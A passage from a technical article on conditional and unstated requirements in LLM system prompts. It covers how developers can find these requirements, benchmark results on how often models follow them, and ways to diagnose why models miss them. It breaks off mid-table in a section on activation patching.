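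Models still did badly when something had to be physically present, as with the car wash. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, models chose driving only 46% of the time on average, even though it is easy to predict that the car must be there. When Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash for seven open-weight models, the preference for walking fell with distance much as it did for a coffee shop. Needing the car made driving more likely at every distance, but in six of the models it did not outweigh the short walk. So a model may miss an unstated requirement because something more prominent in the input favours a different answer, and not only because the requirement is obscure.

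The study also shows that an unwritten condition can mislead a judge. The researchers gave a judge the constraint, for example that a drive-through requires a vehicle, and had it grade answers to both versions of each scenario. When the constraint no longer applied, the judge marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong. A judge that saw only the question, the right answer and the response made no mistakes.

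Agents have more opportunities to go wrong because they take actions instead of just giving advice. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) gave 16 models simulated phone tasks with unstated requirements. For example, an agent asked to delete old documents to free up space should not delete files that have no backup. The best model met every requirement in 48.3% of the 205 scenarios. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least one leading model did poorly on it, so this figure doesn't show how often agents fail in ordinary use.

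### Failures that nobody notices

It would help if models stopped or asked when a requirement was missing. *AM-Bench* (2026) compared fully specified agent tasks with versions that had missing or ambiguous information. When the goal was unclear, the completion rate fell by 57.2 percentage points, partly because agents paused to ask for the information they needed. When a constraint was unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73 points. The developer would see a finished task whether or not the agent had followed the constraints.

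A model that notices a gap doesn't always ask about it. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) found that research agents which recognised an underspecified question usually stated an assumption and carried on. A stated assumption is still useful to a developer who reads it, because it identifies a choice the prompt left open.

### How many outputs a developer has to read

Developers often find missing requirements by reading a few outputs and adding an instruction when something looks wrong. This works badly for conditional requirements. To discover one, the developer must come across an input to which it applies, the model must violate it, and the developer must notice. The chance that a single inspection reveals the requirement is

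*p* = *p*(relevant) × *p*(violated) × *p*(noticed)

where *p*(relevant) is the relevance rate, *p*(violated) is the share of applicable inputs on which the model fails, and *p*(noticed) is the share of those failures that the developer spots. The chance of finding nothing in *N* independent inspections is (1 − *p*)^*N*. To discover the requirement with probability *p*(s), the developer needs this to be no more than 1 − *p*(s). Taking logarithms and solving for *N* gives the formula in Yang and colleagues' paper:

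*N* = log(1 − *p*(s)) / log(1 − *p*(relevant) × *p*(violated) × *p*(noticed))

rounded up to a whole number. If a requirement applies to 20% of inputs, the model violates it half the time and the developer notices every violation, then *p* is 0.1. For a 95% chance of discovery, *N* is log(0.05) / log(0.9) = 28.4, so the developer has to read 29 outputs. Rarer conditions require far more reading:

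| Relevance rate | Violated | Noticed | Random inputs | Applicable inputs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 100% | 29 | 5 |
| 5% | 20% | 100% | 299 | 14 |
| 5% | 20% | 50% | 598 | 29 |
| 1% | 20% | 100% | 1,497 | 14 |

In the last column, the developer reads only outputs for inputs that meet the condition, so *p*(relevant) becomes 1. As a result, 14 of these inputs are as useful as 299 random ones.

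These numbers are for a single requirement. Suppose ten requirements each apply to 5% of inputs, and the model violates each one 20% of the time when it applies. Reading 299 random outputs then gives a 95% chance of finding a violation of any particular requirement, but only about a 60% chance of finding at least one violation of each of the ten, assuming the violations are independent.

The formula also assumes that each inspection uses a fresh input, but developers tend to keep a small set of examples and rerun it after every change to the prompt. If a condition holds for 5% of inputs, there is a 21% chance that a random set of 30 contains none that meet it. In that case, rereading the set will not reveal the requirement. The error analysis in the guessing experiment used 30 training inputs per task, so it may also have missed some rarer conditions.

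*p*(noticed) is probably the hardest of the three numbers to estimate. Unstated requirements are often about things a model should have added, and a developer is less likely to notice a visa warning missing from an itinerary than a wrong price in it. Assuming that developers notice everything is therefore optimistic.

### Start with the conditions

Developers can pick inputs that a requirement applies to before anyone has thought of the requirement, because they only need to know the condition. For example, it is obvious that some trips cross a border, and someone who reads ten answers about foreign trips in a row is likely to start wondering about visas.

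The first step is therefore to list the ways in which inputs differ. The requirements in Yang and colleagues' study suggest some places to look:

| What to look for | Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the user | The user gives an age preference | Suggest suitable activities |
| Missing information | The user gives no preferences | Ask follow-up questions |
| Ambiguity | The place name could mean several places | Clarify which one |
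| Optional content | The product comes with a warranty | Mention it |
| Things that go wrong | The code handles errors | Explain how it does so |

Existing prompts are a poor source of conditional requirements. Only three of the 21 requirements taken from them were conditional, compared with 21 of the 39 from brainstorming and error analysis. Developers may well overlook conditional requirements, but the comparison exaggerates this because the researchers told GPT-4o to avoid overly general requirements, and their brainstorming instructions mentioned forgotten reminders and warnings, which are often conditional. The figure for existing prompts also comes from just three prompts.

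Still, the brainstorming instructions are worth copying, because asking for behaviours whose absence would frustrate users is more specific than asking a model what a good answer should contain. People who handle the exceptions every day, such as a travel agency's complaints staff, can add conditions that neither the developer nor a model would think of.

A model can also find missing requirements by asking the developer questions. *Interactive Prompting Assistant* (Le, Le-Anh and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that does this while someone is still writing a prompt. In one example, a developer describes an online checkout, and the tool asks what should happen if payment fails. The answer is a conditional requirement that the cart stay as it is and no order be created if payment fails.

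They tested the tool on 100 software tasks with 353 known gaps, which included ambiguities and contradictions as well as missing information. Three language models played the part of the developer. The simulated developers addressed 15.6–31.2% of the gaps on their own, 62.6–75.1% with questions after they had finished writing, and 75.6–79.6% with questions both during and after writing. Asking only after writing therefore gave most of the benefit, and asking during writing as well added 4.5–13 percentage points.

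The percentages count attempts to address a gap, whether or not the result was right. The simulated developers also received the intended answer whenever they accepted a question about a known gap, but a real developer may not have decided what should happen when a payment fails.

*ReqElicitGym* (2026) tested how well models interview users about the software they want. It found that questions about new topics uncovered unspoken requirements more often than questions that clarified something the user had already said. For a trip advisor, "Who besides holidaymakers will use this?" is probably a better question than "What do you mean by friendly?"

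Transcripts of conversations with users are another source of unstated requirements. *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (2026) describes a system that infers these requirements from interviews by considering how an organisation works. At the one company that tried it, experts thought 75% of the inferred requirements could save time. The researchers saw the inferred requirements mainly as a way to start better conversations, and they warn that a plausible requirement may conflict with the law or what people want.

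Experts' existing comments on drafts can serve the same purpose. In five of six fields in *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026), a system that learned criteria from such comments covered more of the experts' criteria than its initial list did. The system's precision fell slightly on average, so someone still has to remove the criteria that don't belong.

### Find or generate inputs for each condition

The best inputs are real ones. If 5% of requests are from solo travellers, a log of 1,000 requests should contain about 50, which is plenty. The developer has to generate inputs before launch, when there is no log, and for conditions too rare to find even in a large log.

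Asking a model for test inputs tends to produce the common cases. *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (2026), which tests programs, avoids this by having the model first list the situations that could arise and then write inputs for them. A list of conditions serves the same purpose here.

Some conditions depend on data outside the request, such as whether a customer's ticket is refundable. *EDGEGEN* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this when generating test cases for customer-service agents. The system extracts rules from the company's policy and considers combinations of up to five of them, at most 32 in total. A model removes contradictory combinations. For each remaining combination, the system searches a database for records that make it possible and writes a customer request around them.

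In one case, a customer wants to exchange a delivered water bottle for a hoodie, which the policy forbids because the two are different types of product. Before accepting a case, the system checks that the records exist and that they justify a refusal. Without that check, a test could mark an agent wrong for allowing a valid exchange.

The system starts from written rules, so it can't find a requirement missing from the policy. But a developer could apply the same steps to a list of conditions and their combinations instead. For example, a solo traveller going abroad may need advice on whom to contact if they lose their passport, which a developer might not think of when considering solo travel and foreign travel separately.

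Generated inputs can be too explicit about the condition. A model asked for a request from a solo traveller will probably write "I'm travelling alone", whereas a real customer might ask for a room for one and somewhere safe to eat in the evening. It helps to ask for some inputs that meet the condition without naming it.

### Read the outputs with the condition in view

The developer then runs the current prompt on perhaps 14 inputs for each condition and reads the outputs one condition at a time, which makes missing content easier to notice. When reading a page headed "trip crosses a border", for example, the developer can ask what these travellers need that others don't.

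A developer can also use the formula to estimate an upper limit on the violation rate when no violations appear. If a model violated a requirement on 20% of applicable inputs, the chance of seeing no violation in 14 such inputs would be 0.8^14, or about 4%. Fourteen clean outputs on applicable inputs are therefore good evidence that the violation rate is below 20%, provided that the developer would have noticed a violation. Getting the same assurance for a rate of 5% takes 59 clean outputs.

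Running one model several times on the same input is an unreliable way to find what the prompt leaves open, because the outputs often agree anyway. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, studied this in programming tasks. One task was to find the maximum value in a list that mixed integers, decimals and text, but the description did not say which values should count. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number of any kind, while the hidden tests expected the largest integer.

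The researchers used the same logarithmic formula to decide how many samples to draw before concluding that a model had settled on one interpretation. Models settled on a wrong one in 3% of tasks from one standard benchmark and in up to 32% from another. With deliberately underspecified descriptions, the rate for one benchmark rose from about 10% to more than 50%. Clarifying questions based on differences between the model's own answers did not reliably help, because those answers might all share the same mistaken assumption.

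Comparing outputs from different models works better than comparing several from the same model. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) cites results from Orchid, a study of ambiguous programming tasks, in which two programs by the same model behaved differently on 28% of inputs and two programs by different models on 57%. If one model warns a solo traveller about walking home at night and another doesn't, the developer can see that they need to decide whether to require the warning. Agreement between models is weaker evidence that the prompt is complete, since every model may leave out the same thing.

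A model can also search for omissions. *Rubricon* (2026) describes a loop for improving lists of grading criteria. In one step, the system writes a response that satisfies the current list, and a reviewer points out what the response is missing. The system turns valid omissions into new criteria but rejects those that matter only because of the approach that response took.

This last step needs care with a system prompt, because an omission that matters only for some inputs may be the conditional requirement the developer is looking for. The reviewer should therefore say which inputs the omission matters for. Testing a second set of inputs that meet the condition will show whether the omission recurs.

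### Decide what to write down

Not every requirement belongs in the prompt. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) gives "respond in the same language" as an example of one that usually need not be stated. *LHAW* (2026), which removes details from agent tasks to see what happens, scores each detail on how critical it is and how easily a model could guess it. The same two questions work for conditional requirements, and reading the outputs has already provided evidence about the second. Here is how a developer might decide for the trip advisor, with invented counts:

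| Condition | Action | Missed when unstated | Harm if missed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trip crosses a border | Mention visa and entry rules | 6 of 14 | The traveller is turned back | Write it down |
| The place name is ambiguous | Ask which place | 3 of 14 | The whole itinerary is wrong | Write it down |
| The user mentions a severe allergy | Suggest only suitable food | 0 of 14 | Serious illness | Write it down |
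| The user writes in Spanish | Reply in Spanish | 0 of 14 | The user has to ask again | Leave it out |
| The user mentions a birthday | Suggest something festive | 9 of 14 | Very little | Leave it out |

The allergy requirement goes in the prompt even though the model met it in all 14 outputs, because 14 successes can't rule out a failure rate of 10%, which would be far too high. The birthday requirement stays out of the prompt, although the model usually misses it, because models follow each requirement less reliably as the list grows.

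Stating a requirement in the prompt helps most when the model would otherwise miss it. When Li and colleagues added a clause stating the hidden constraint, Llama 4 Scout chose the right action 16 percentage points more often than it did with an irrelevant clause of similar length. The seven models that had missed the fewest constraints gained at most 7 points.

Each requirement in the prompt should say when it applies, so that an instruction about border crossings doesn't put visa warnings into domestic itineraries. The test set should still cover the requirements left out of the prompt, with inputs they apply to, because a model update can break behavior that was correct without an instruction, even if the prompt stays the same.

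## How often models follow conditional requirements that are stated

Even when a prompt states a conditional requirement, the model has to notice when it applies. Models from 2024 and early 2025 were bad at this when the prompt came from a real application. In AGENTIF, the benchmark by Qi and colleagues, GPT-4o met 58.0% of the requirements that always applied but only 35.1% of the conditional ones. In tests with a single rule or a single decision, however, even models that did poorly in AGENTIF can make few mistakes about conditions.

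### Long prompts from real applications

Qi and colleagues released AGENTIF in May 2025. They collected the system prompts of 50 agents, 40 from public code on GitHub and 10 from business workflows already in use. GPT-4o drafted about 20 user requests for each agent, and annotators rewrote them to resemble real ones. This produced 707 instructions, each made up of a system prompt and a request. The average instruction has 1,723 words and 11.9 requirements.

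By their count, about 42.6% of the requirements in real applications are conditional. AGENTIF compares these with *plain* requirements, which the prompt states directly and which always apply, and with *example* requirements, which the prompt conveys only by showing a sample of the output. It also sorts the same requirements by content into formatting, meaning and *tools*, such as which functions an agent may call. These are some of the results, as percentages of requirements met:

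| Model | Plain | Conditional | Gap (points) | Tools | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 59.8 | 37.5 | 22.3 | 43.2 | 80.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58.0 | 35.1 | 22.9 | 43.2 | 80.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.3 | 36.9 | 20.4 | 43.3 | 69.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.1 | 41.4 | 14.7 | 44.4 | 87.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.1 | 35.0 | 20.1 | 42.8 | 84.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54.9 | 41.5 | 13.4 | 40.8 | 84.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 36.6 | 16.9 | 43.5 | 71.4 |

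These models are now several generations old, so their scores are out of date. On average, the 15 models in the study scored about 19 points lower on conditional requirements than on plain ones, and the gap was never below 13 points. Conditional requirements were the lowest-scoring category for every model except DeepSeek-V3, which did slightly worse on tools. Most of the other models scored only 3 to 8 points higher on tools than on conditional requirements.

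Models that did better overall were not reliably better at following conditional requirements. o1-mini ranked first overall but seventh on conditional requirements, while DeepSeek-V3 did the reverse. Llama 3.1 8B scored slightly higher on conditional requirements than Llama 3.1 70B. Reasoning before answering also made no obvious difference, since DeepSeek-R1, which does this, scored almost the same as DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't.

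### How many conditional requirements were scored

AGENTIF scores a conditional requirement only when it applies. The paper doesn't say how many applied, but the published scores allow an estimate because the overall score is an average over all scored requirements. Weights of about 81% for plain, 9% for conditional and 10% for example requirements reproduce the overall scores of all 15 models to within 0.3 points. If 42.6% of the benchmark's 8,415 requirements are conditional, only about one in seven of those, or roughly 500 per model, applied to the request at hand.

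With 500 cases, the margin of error is about 4 points, so many of the differences between models on conditional requirements could be due to chance. The gap between conditional and plain requirements is too large to be due to chance.

Conditional requirements also affect AGENTIF's overall score much less than one would expect from the 42.6% figure. If o1-mini had met every conditional requirement that applied, its overall score would have risen from 59.8% to only about 66%.

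A bigger worry is that GPT-4o decided whether each condition held, and the annotators reviewed the questions it had to answer but not its answers. About 3,100 conditional requirements would not have applied. If GPT-4o wrongly counted 5% of them as applying, about 155 of the roughly 500 cases it scored should have been left out. If all 155 counted as failures, o1-mini's true score on conditional requirements would be about 55%, and its gap would be 5 points instead of 22.

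That calculation is pessimistic because some of the wrongly included requirements would be prohibitions, which a model satisfies by doing nothing. But the real error rate is unknown, so the size of the gap is much less certain than a 4-point margin implies.

Part of the gap may also come from unclear writing, because the conditional group includes rules whose "if" the prompt left unwritten.

### Differences in content, length and position

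Conditional requirements might also be harder for reasons unrelated to their conditions. For example, they could involve tools more often than unconditional requirements do, as in "If the user asks about the weather, call the forecast function."

The mix of content types can't be the whole explanation, though. If models met conditional tool, formatting and meaning requirements as often as other requirements of the same type, the conditional score would be an average of the scores for the three types, so it couldn't be lower than the lowest of them. For 14 of the 15 models it was lower. Requirements may still differ within a type, since conditional formatting rules may be more intricate than plain ones.

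Prompt length is harder to rule out as a cause of the gap. In AGENTIF, models generally did worse as instructions got longer or contained more requirements, and they almost never met every requirement when instructions exceeded 6,000 words. Length affects both conditional and unconditional requirements when they appear in the same prompt, so it would produce a gap only if conditional requirements were concentrated in longer prompts. They may well be, because a prompt that covers many situations tends to be long.

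AGENTIF has no results by position in the prompt, but two newer benchmarks provide some evidence on whether a requirement's position matters. *ComplexIF* (2026) spreads requirements over the turns of a conversation. Models broke early requirements no more often than recent ones, and conversation length made no detectable difference between four and ten turns. But with three requirements, most models' pass rates were only about a third of what they were with one.

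*LIFT* (2026) limits each requirement to one part of the output, such as a section of a document. Adding requirements elsewhere in the document had little effect on the strongest models. Each step up in the density of requirements lowered GPT-5.5's performance by about 1.5%, compared with 5.5% for the much smaller GPT-5 nano.

Neither benchmark separates conditional requirements from others, and a turn in a conversation isn't the same as a place in a long system prompt. Still, the results suggest that position is unlikely to explain a 19-point gap, and that prompts with many requirements are less of a problem for strong models than they used to be, at least when each requirement has a clearly marked place.

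### Choosing between branches

A year before AGENTIF, *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) isolated one form of conditional instruction. Its benchmark, ComplexBench, groups 1,150 instructions by how their requirements fit together. In an *And* instruction, all the requirements apply at once. A *Chain* is a sequence of tasks. A *Selection* has branches, as when the model must describe a painting in English if it contains an animal and in Chinese otherwise.

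A judge answered yes-or-no questions about each output. The scores below are the percentages answered "yes":

| Model | And | Chain | Selection | Selection and Chain together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.1 | 76.6 | 76.5 | 67.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.6 | 78.0 | 72.4 | 60.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 85.8 | 73.3 | 70.6 | 57.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84.5 | 64.4 | 56.1 | 50.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 73.7 | 56.0 | 48.8 | 41.8 |

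Selection was clearly harder than And, but for GPT-4, the best model, it was no harder than Chain, which requires a sequence of steps. Conditions therefore weren't uniquely difficult. GPT-4's score fell as instructions became more nested, from 81.5% on a single choice between branches to 77.2% with two levels of structure and 69.4% with three or more.

Part of the gap comes from the scoring. When a model chooses the wrong branch, ComplexBench fails it on every question about the correct one. Suppose a model picks the right branch 90% of the time and then meets each requirement 88% of the time, as GPT-4 does on And instructions. With one question about the choice and two about the branch, it would score about 83%, close to GPT-4's actual score on single choices. So choosing the wrong branch around 10% of the time could by itself produce most of the gap.

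This way of scoring is reasonable, since a good English description is no use to someone who needed Chinese. *VCIFBench* (2026), which tests instructions about videos, found that when a model took the wrong branch or kept both, it often failed later requirements as well.

ComplexBench also avoids a weakness of AGENTIF, which tests only cases where the condition holds. Its annotators had initially made the first of two branches the correct one about 70% of the time, so a model that always took the first branch would have looked competent. Wen and colleagues corrected this by writing extra versions of the instructions in which other branches were correct.

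A group of versions counted as passed only if the model met every requirement in all of them. To pass the group about paintings, for example, a model had to handle both the *Mona Lisa* and a picture of a galloping horse. On groups with nested choices, GPT-4 passed 14.9%, and the smaller models passed none.

Newer models can also get one version right and the other wrong. The paired scenarios by Li and colleagues are much simpler but leave the constraint unstated. GPT-5.4 usually chose the right action in both versions for only 63 of the 100 pairs.

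### Finding the rules that apply

*RuleWeaver*, released in August 2026, tests how well models answer questions when only a few of many rules matter, as with a company handbook. Each of its 96 questions comes with a scenario and a pool of 200 rules, five of which are needed for the answer. The rules began as simple "if, then" statements from government reports, how-to guides, contracts and book texts. The researchers then complicated each one in five rounds, for example by adding another requirement or an exception.

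Recall, the share of the necessary rules that the model cited, was lower when the five rules came from different kinds of text:

| Model | Recall, rules from one source | Recall, rules from several sources |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.9% | 59.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.4% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.2% | 52.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.8% | 45.8% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 48.3% | 39.6% |

The 11 models averaged about 65% with one source and 53% with several. They cited all five rules in only 28% of their answers, and about two-thirds of those answers misapplied at least one rule, so finding the right rules was only part of the difficulty.

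Irrelevant rules caused many of the omissions. MiniMax-M2.7 cited 84.8% of the rules it needed when it received only those five, but 58.5% when it received the full pool of 200. A model could therefore follow a conditional requirement much more reliably in a developer's short test prompt than in the finished system.

Models correctly applied 34.6% of exceptions, the lowest share for any type of rule, compared with 42.7% of rules that conflict with others. These figures count a rule as a failure if the model never cited it, and the types of rule also differ in wording and subject, so the 8-point difference is only modest evidence that exceptions are especially hard.

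RuleWeaver probably understates how well models do in normal use, because it tested them with reasoning switched off wherever possible. All its rules are conditional, so it has no score for unconditional rules to compare with. A model can also act on a rule without citing it. Even so, the 2026 models it tested missed, on average, between a third and a half of the rules they needed.

### When the condition is hard to miss

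Models do much better when a prompt contains one conspicuous rule. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* added artificial rules to its prompts, such as one saying that a patient's note is urgent if it mentions "saffron". Every model with at least 3 billion parameters, small by current standards, followed the rules in 85–96% of cases overall.

The models' errors were concentrated in a few kinds of cases. Some models did badly on rules that applied only when two code words both appeared. One 4-billion-parameter model followed such rules 48% of the time for one type of decision and 100% for another. Models correctly ignored most decoy words, but when a note contained a longer word with the code word inside it, such as "velvetwood" for "velvet", they were right only 28–31% of the time.

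Error rates were even lower in a test of professional ethics. In *CONTEXTADAPT*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026) gave 12 models scenarios from medicine, law, finance and national security, some of which involved a recognised exception to a professional rule. In one, a solicitor's client is unconscious in hospital, a filing deadline is today, and the right step is uncontroversial, so the solicitor may act without instructions. In another, the client has missed two calls and there is no deadline, so the solicitor must keep trying to reach them.

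In the study, published in September 2026, models missed an applicable exception in 3.5% of the relevant responses and wrongly invoked one in 1.3%.

These rates are not directly comparable with AGENTIF's, because the prompts didn't state the professional rules and the models had to know them from training. But the results show that models can often tell when an exception applies if they know the rule and the right answer depends on it.

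Both studies tested Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 94.5% and 90.8% on the professional scenarios but only 35.0% and 36.6% on AGENTIF's conditional requirements. Newer models therefore aren't the reason for the difference. The tasks measure different things, and the most likely reason for the gap is that each scenario asks for one decision and the prompt tells the model to think it through, whereas an AGENTIF prompt sets about a dozen requirements and the user's request may contain no hint of them.

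The low error rates also depend on which exceptions the researchers chose, because there were only 24 exception scenarios. Models did 2.5 points worse on these than on scenarios testing the default rules, but removing a single scenario template could change that difference to anywhere from 5.7 points worse to 1.2 points better.

In a second experiment, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi changed how serious the consequences were while keeping the correct action the same, and found much larger errors in some cases. For example, one rule requires doctors to be honest with patients about errors, including minor ones. Llama 3.1 70B always acted appropriately when the consequences were serious but only 8.8% of the time when they were minor, as if the rule applied only to errors with serious consequences.

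Models made the opposite error with confidentiality. Gemma 3 27B protected a patient's information in 92.5% of low-stakes responses but only 30.0% of high-stakes ones, although neither situation was serious enough to meet the exception for disclosure. Ten of the 12 models did worse when the stakes were high. These high-stakes cases came close to meeting the exception, and the 1.3% rate of wrongly invoked exceptions is a poor predictor of how models handle them.

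### Totals that hide the conditional requirements

The strongest models of late 2026 include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. None of them appears to have a published AGENTIF score, or a separate score for conditional requirements on any other benchmark. Many newer scores measure instruction following in general, but they don't show how often models follow conditional requirements.

Leading models score above 80% on IFEval, whose requirements are simple and mostly mechanical. Ai2, the research institute that built the harder IFBench, reported a top score of 82.9% on it, by Grok 4.20. Surge AI, which produces data for training and testing models, says leading models have also largely mastered the kinds of requirement in AdvancedIF, a benchmark it helped Meta build. Surge AI describes those requirements as simple, independent and explicit, so mastering them is only weak evidence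 that models can follow conditional requirements.

Surge AI built ComplexConstraints to be closer to professional work. It has 75 prompts and 1,559 grading criteria, and the best models scored under 40% when it came out. One prompt asks for office equipment within a budget of £500 per person, except for the boss. But the benchmark also tests planning, multi-step calculation, prohibitions and unstated requirements. The published score combines all of these, so a model could meet every conditional requirement and still score badly because it fails at other tasks, such as planning a staff rota.

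A model can have a low total score even if it meets most individual requirements. The average prompt has about 21 criteria. If a prompt passes only when the output meets all of them, a model that meets each criterion 95% of the time, independently, would pass about 34% of prompts.

A benchmark in which every rule is conditional can also obscure how well models handle conditions. *GUIDEBENCH* (Diao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 537 rules, each with a condition and an operation to carry out when the condition holds. Models apply sets of these rules in tasks such as deciding whether two product listings match. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored about 87%, and GPT-4o scored 86.5%.

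Those total scores mainly reflect general knowledge rather than the ability to follow conditional rules. When Diao and colleagues took the rules out of the prompt, GPT-4o still got most answers right, scoring 80.9%. On auditing tasks, including the rules raised its score only from 94.8% to 96.5%.

The mathematics tasks are more revealing because general knowledge helps less. Many of them involve working out which shopping coupons can be combined. GPT-4o scored 7.7% without the rules and 13.5% with them, while DeepSeek-R1 reached 65.4%. Most of the mistakes that Diao and colleagues examined were errors of logic. The tasks also require arithmetic and finding the best combination, so they don't test condition-checking alone either.

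### Whether conditional requirements are still the weakest

A benchmark can show that models do worst on conditional requirements only if it scores them separately from other requirements in comparable prompts. AGENTIF did this in 2025, and nearly every model scored lowest on conditional requirements. ComplexBench comes close to doing this, and GPT-4 had as much trouble with its sequences as with its conditions. RuleWeaver shows that 2026 models still miss many conditional rules in a large pool, but it doesn't show whether they would do better with unconditional ones.

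The older results are mixed on whether better models have a smaller gap. In ComplexBench, the difference between And and Selection scores was 28 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 12 for GPT-4, which suggests that the gap shrinks as models improve. In AGENTIF, however, o1-mini had the best overall score and one of the largest gaps. This is partly because a model that scores higher on plain requirements can lose more points on conditional ones, but o1-mini also met fewer conditional requirements than several models ranked below it.

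A developer choosing a model in late 2026 therefore can't rely on a general instruction-following leaderboard to compare how well candidates handle conditions. The RuleWeaver results suggest testing them with the full system prompt, since a model that follows a visa rule when that is the only rule may overlook it among 200 others.

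## Why models miss them: telling a failed condition check from a failed action

Suppose a trip advisor's prompt includes "If the trip crosses a border, mention visa rules", and the model writes an itinerary for a French traveller's week in Vietnam without mentioning them. The model may not have recognized that the requirement applies to this trip, which is a failed condition check. Or it may have recognized this and still omitted the visa rules, which is a failed action. The itinerary looks the same either way, but rewriting the condition can help only if the condition check failed.

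### Delete the condition and run the case again

The simplest test is to delete the condition, so the rule always applies, and rerun the failed case with the rest of the prompt unchanged. The rule becomes "Mention visa rules". If the model now mentions them, it probably failed the condition check before, and if it still doesn't, it probably failed at the action.

Qi and colleagues tested o1-mini, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 by taking every conditional requirement that each model had failed in AGENTIF, removing the condition and running the case again. The models then met more than 30% of these requirements, and the researchers attribute those failures to the condition check. The action may account for the rest, up to 70%, and so for most of the failures in their data.

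This result is consistent with the large gap between conditional and plain requirements. Out of every 100 conditional requirements that applied, GPT-4o met about 35 and missed 65. If deleting the condition fixes 30% of the misses, GPT-4o would meet about 20 more, for a total of 55, which is close to the 58% of plain requirements it met. Failed condition checks could therefore explain most of the gap but only a minority of the failures, because GPT-4o often missed plain requirements too.

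The same calculation gives o1-mini 56%, compared with 60% for plain requirements, and QwQ-32B 55%, compared with 57.5%. For DeepSeek-R1, the result is higher than its rate for plain requirements. The calculation assumes that models would still meet the requirements they had already met, which nobody checked. If it is roughly right, fixing every condition check in prompts like these would still leave a model missing more than four requirements in ten.

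### What the deletion test gets wrong

The experiment has no control for rewording. Any edit to a prompt can change the output, and because Qi and colleagues reran only the failures, a change in outcome could only count as a rescue. A control would reword the rule but keep its condition, such as "Visa rules must appear in any itinerary that crosses a border". If deleting the condition rescued 18 of 50 failed cases and rewording rescued 7, removing the condition would account for only about 11 of the 50, or 22% instead of 36%.

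Mistakes by the judge also inflate the share of failures attributed to the condition check. If the judge mistakes a domestic trip for a foreign one, it will fail a model that correctly left out visa rules. The model would then mention visa rules when told to do so unconditionally, and the experiment would record a failed condition check even though the model had checked the condition correctly. A person should therefore confirm that the condition holds before anyone runs the test.

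The test can also err in the opposite direction, by attributing too many failures to the action. A model might get the condition wrong and also be unable to carry out the action, so it still fails when the condition is deleted. Or it might have overlooked the rule in the middle of a long prompt, and could easily overlook the shorter version too.

Deleting some conditions changes the task. Without its condition, "If you use Markdown, use second-level headings" becomes an order to use headings, so a model that had been writing plain paragraphs would have to change its format. The test works best for conditions on the input.

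A less drastic version keeps the rule unchanged and adds "This trip crosses a border" to the traveller's request, which tells the model that the condition holds. If the model then mentions visas, it can follow the rule when told that the condition holds. The control adds an irrelevant sentence of about the same length instead.

To diagnose over-application, the developer can delete the whole requirement. If the model still puts visa warnings into domestic itineraries, it adds them by default, and the condition isn't the cause.

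### Asking the model about the condition

Asking the model whether the trip crosses a border can reveal a failed condition check but can't rule one out. The model may answer correctly when asked even if it didn't check the condition while writing the itinerary.

*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* shows how large the gap can be between recognizing a situation and acting correctly on it. The system prompt told Gemma 4 31B to answer only in English, and a user later asked for a reply in French. The model obeyed the system prompt 61.7% of the time when one unrelated exchange was added to the conversation, but never when eight were added. When asked directly whether the instructions conflicted, it was almost always right, regardless of the conversation's length. This experiment tested conflicting instructions, so it is only an analogy for conditional ones, but a model could plausibly recognize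 that a visa rule at the top of a long conversation applies and still not follow it.

If a model reasons in writing before it answers, the developer can also read the reasoning. The same study used this reasoning to sort failures by where the first error occurred. With a conditional requirement such as the visa rule, the model might never mention the rule in its reasoning, or might mention it but wrongly conclude that the trip is domestic. It might also conclude that the itinerary needs visa rules but then leave them out.

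Models in that study went wrong in very different ways. Qwen3.6-35B mostly chose the wrong instruction when the two conflicting ones were close together, but increasingly overlooked the relevant one as the conversation grew. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to protect confidential information, its reasoning had usually reached the right decision, but its answer didn't follow it. A diagnosis for one model, or for short test conversations, may therefore not carry over to other models or longer conversations. Written reasoning is an imperfect record of what a model computes, and the researchers treat it only as evidence.

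### Inside a model that follows the rule

A model may not check the condition separately from choosing the action. It could do both in a single step from input to output. In August 2026, Thavarasa and Sukumar looked for a separate condition check and action inside three small open models. Their rule was to answer "dog" for any number above 5 and "cat" for the rest. Each prompt contained the rule, eight worked examples and a new number, and the model had to complete the answer with one word.

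A language model processes its prompt in a series of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an *activation*, for every word or piece of a word in the prompt. *Activation patching* tests what an activation contributes. Researchers run the model on one prompt and save the activation at, say, layer 20. They then run it on a second prompt, replace the activation at layer 20 with the saved one, and let the model finish. If the answer changes, the saved activation contained something that affects the answer.

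With only one rule, this wouldn't separate the check from the action. Changing the number from 8 to 3 makes the condition false and also changes the answer to "cat". If copying an activation from the second prompt turns "dog" into "cat", it could have carried either the fact that the condition is false or the word "cat". Thavarasa and Sukumar got around this with a swapped rule, in which numbers above 5 give "cat" and the rest give "dog". They copied activations from three prompts into a run of a base prompt (the numbers here are examples):

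| Prompt | Condition | Its own answer | Base run's answer if the activation carries the condition | Base run's answer if it carries the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: original rule, 8 | True | Dog | – | – |
| Original rule, 3 | False | Cat | Cat | Cat |
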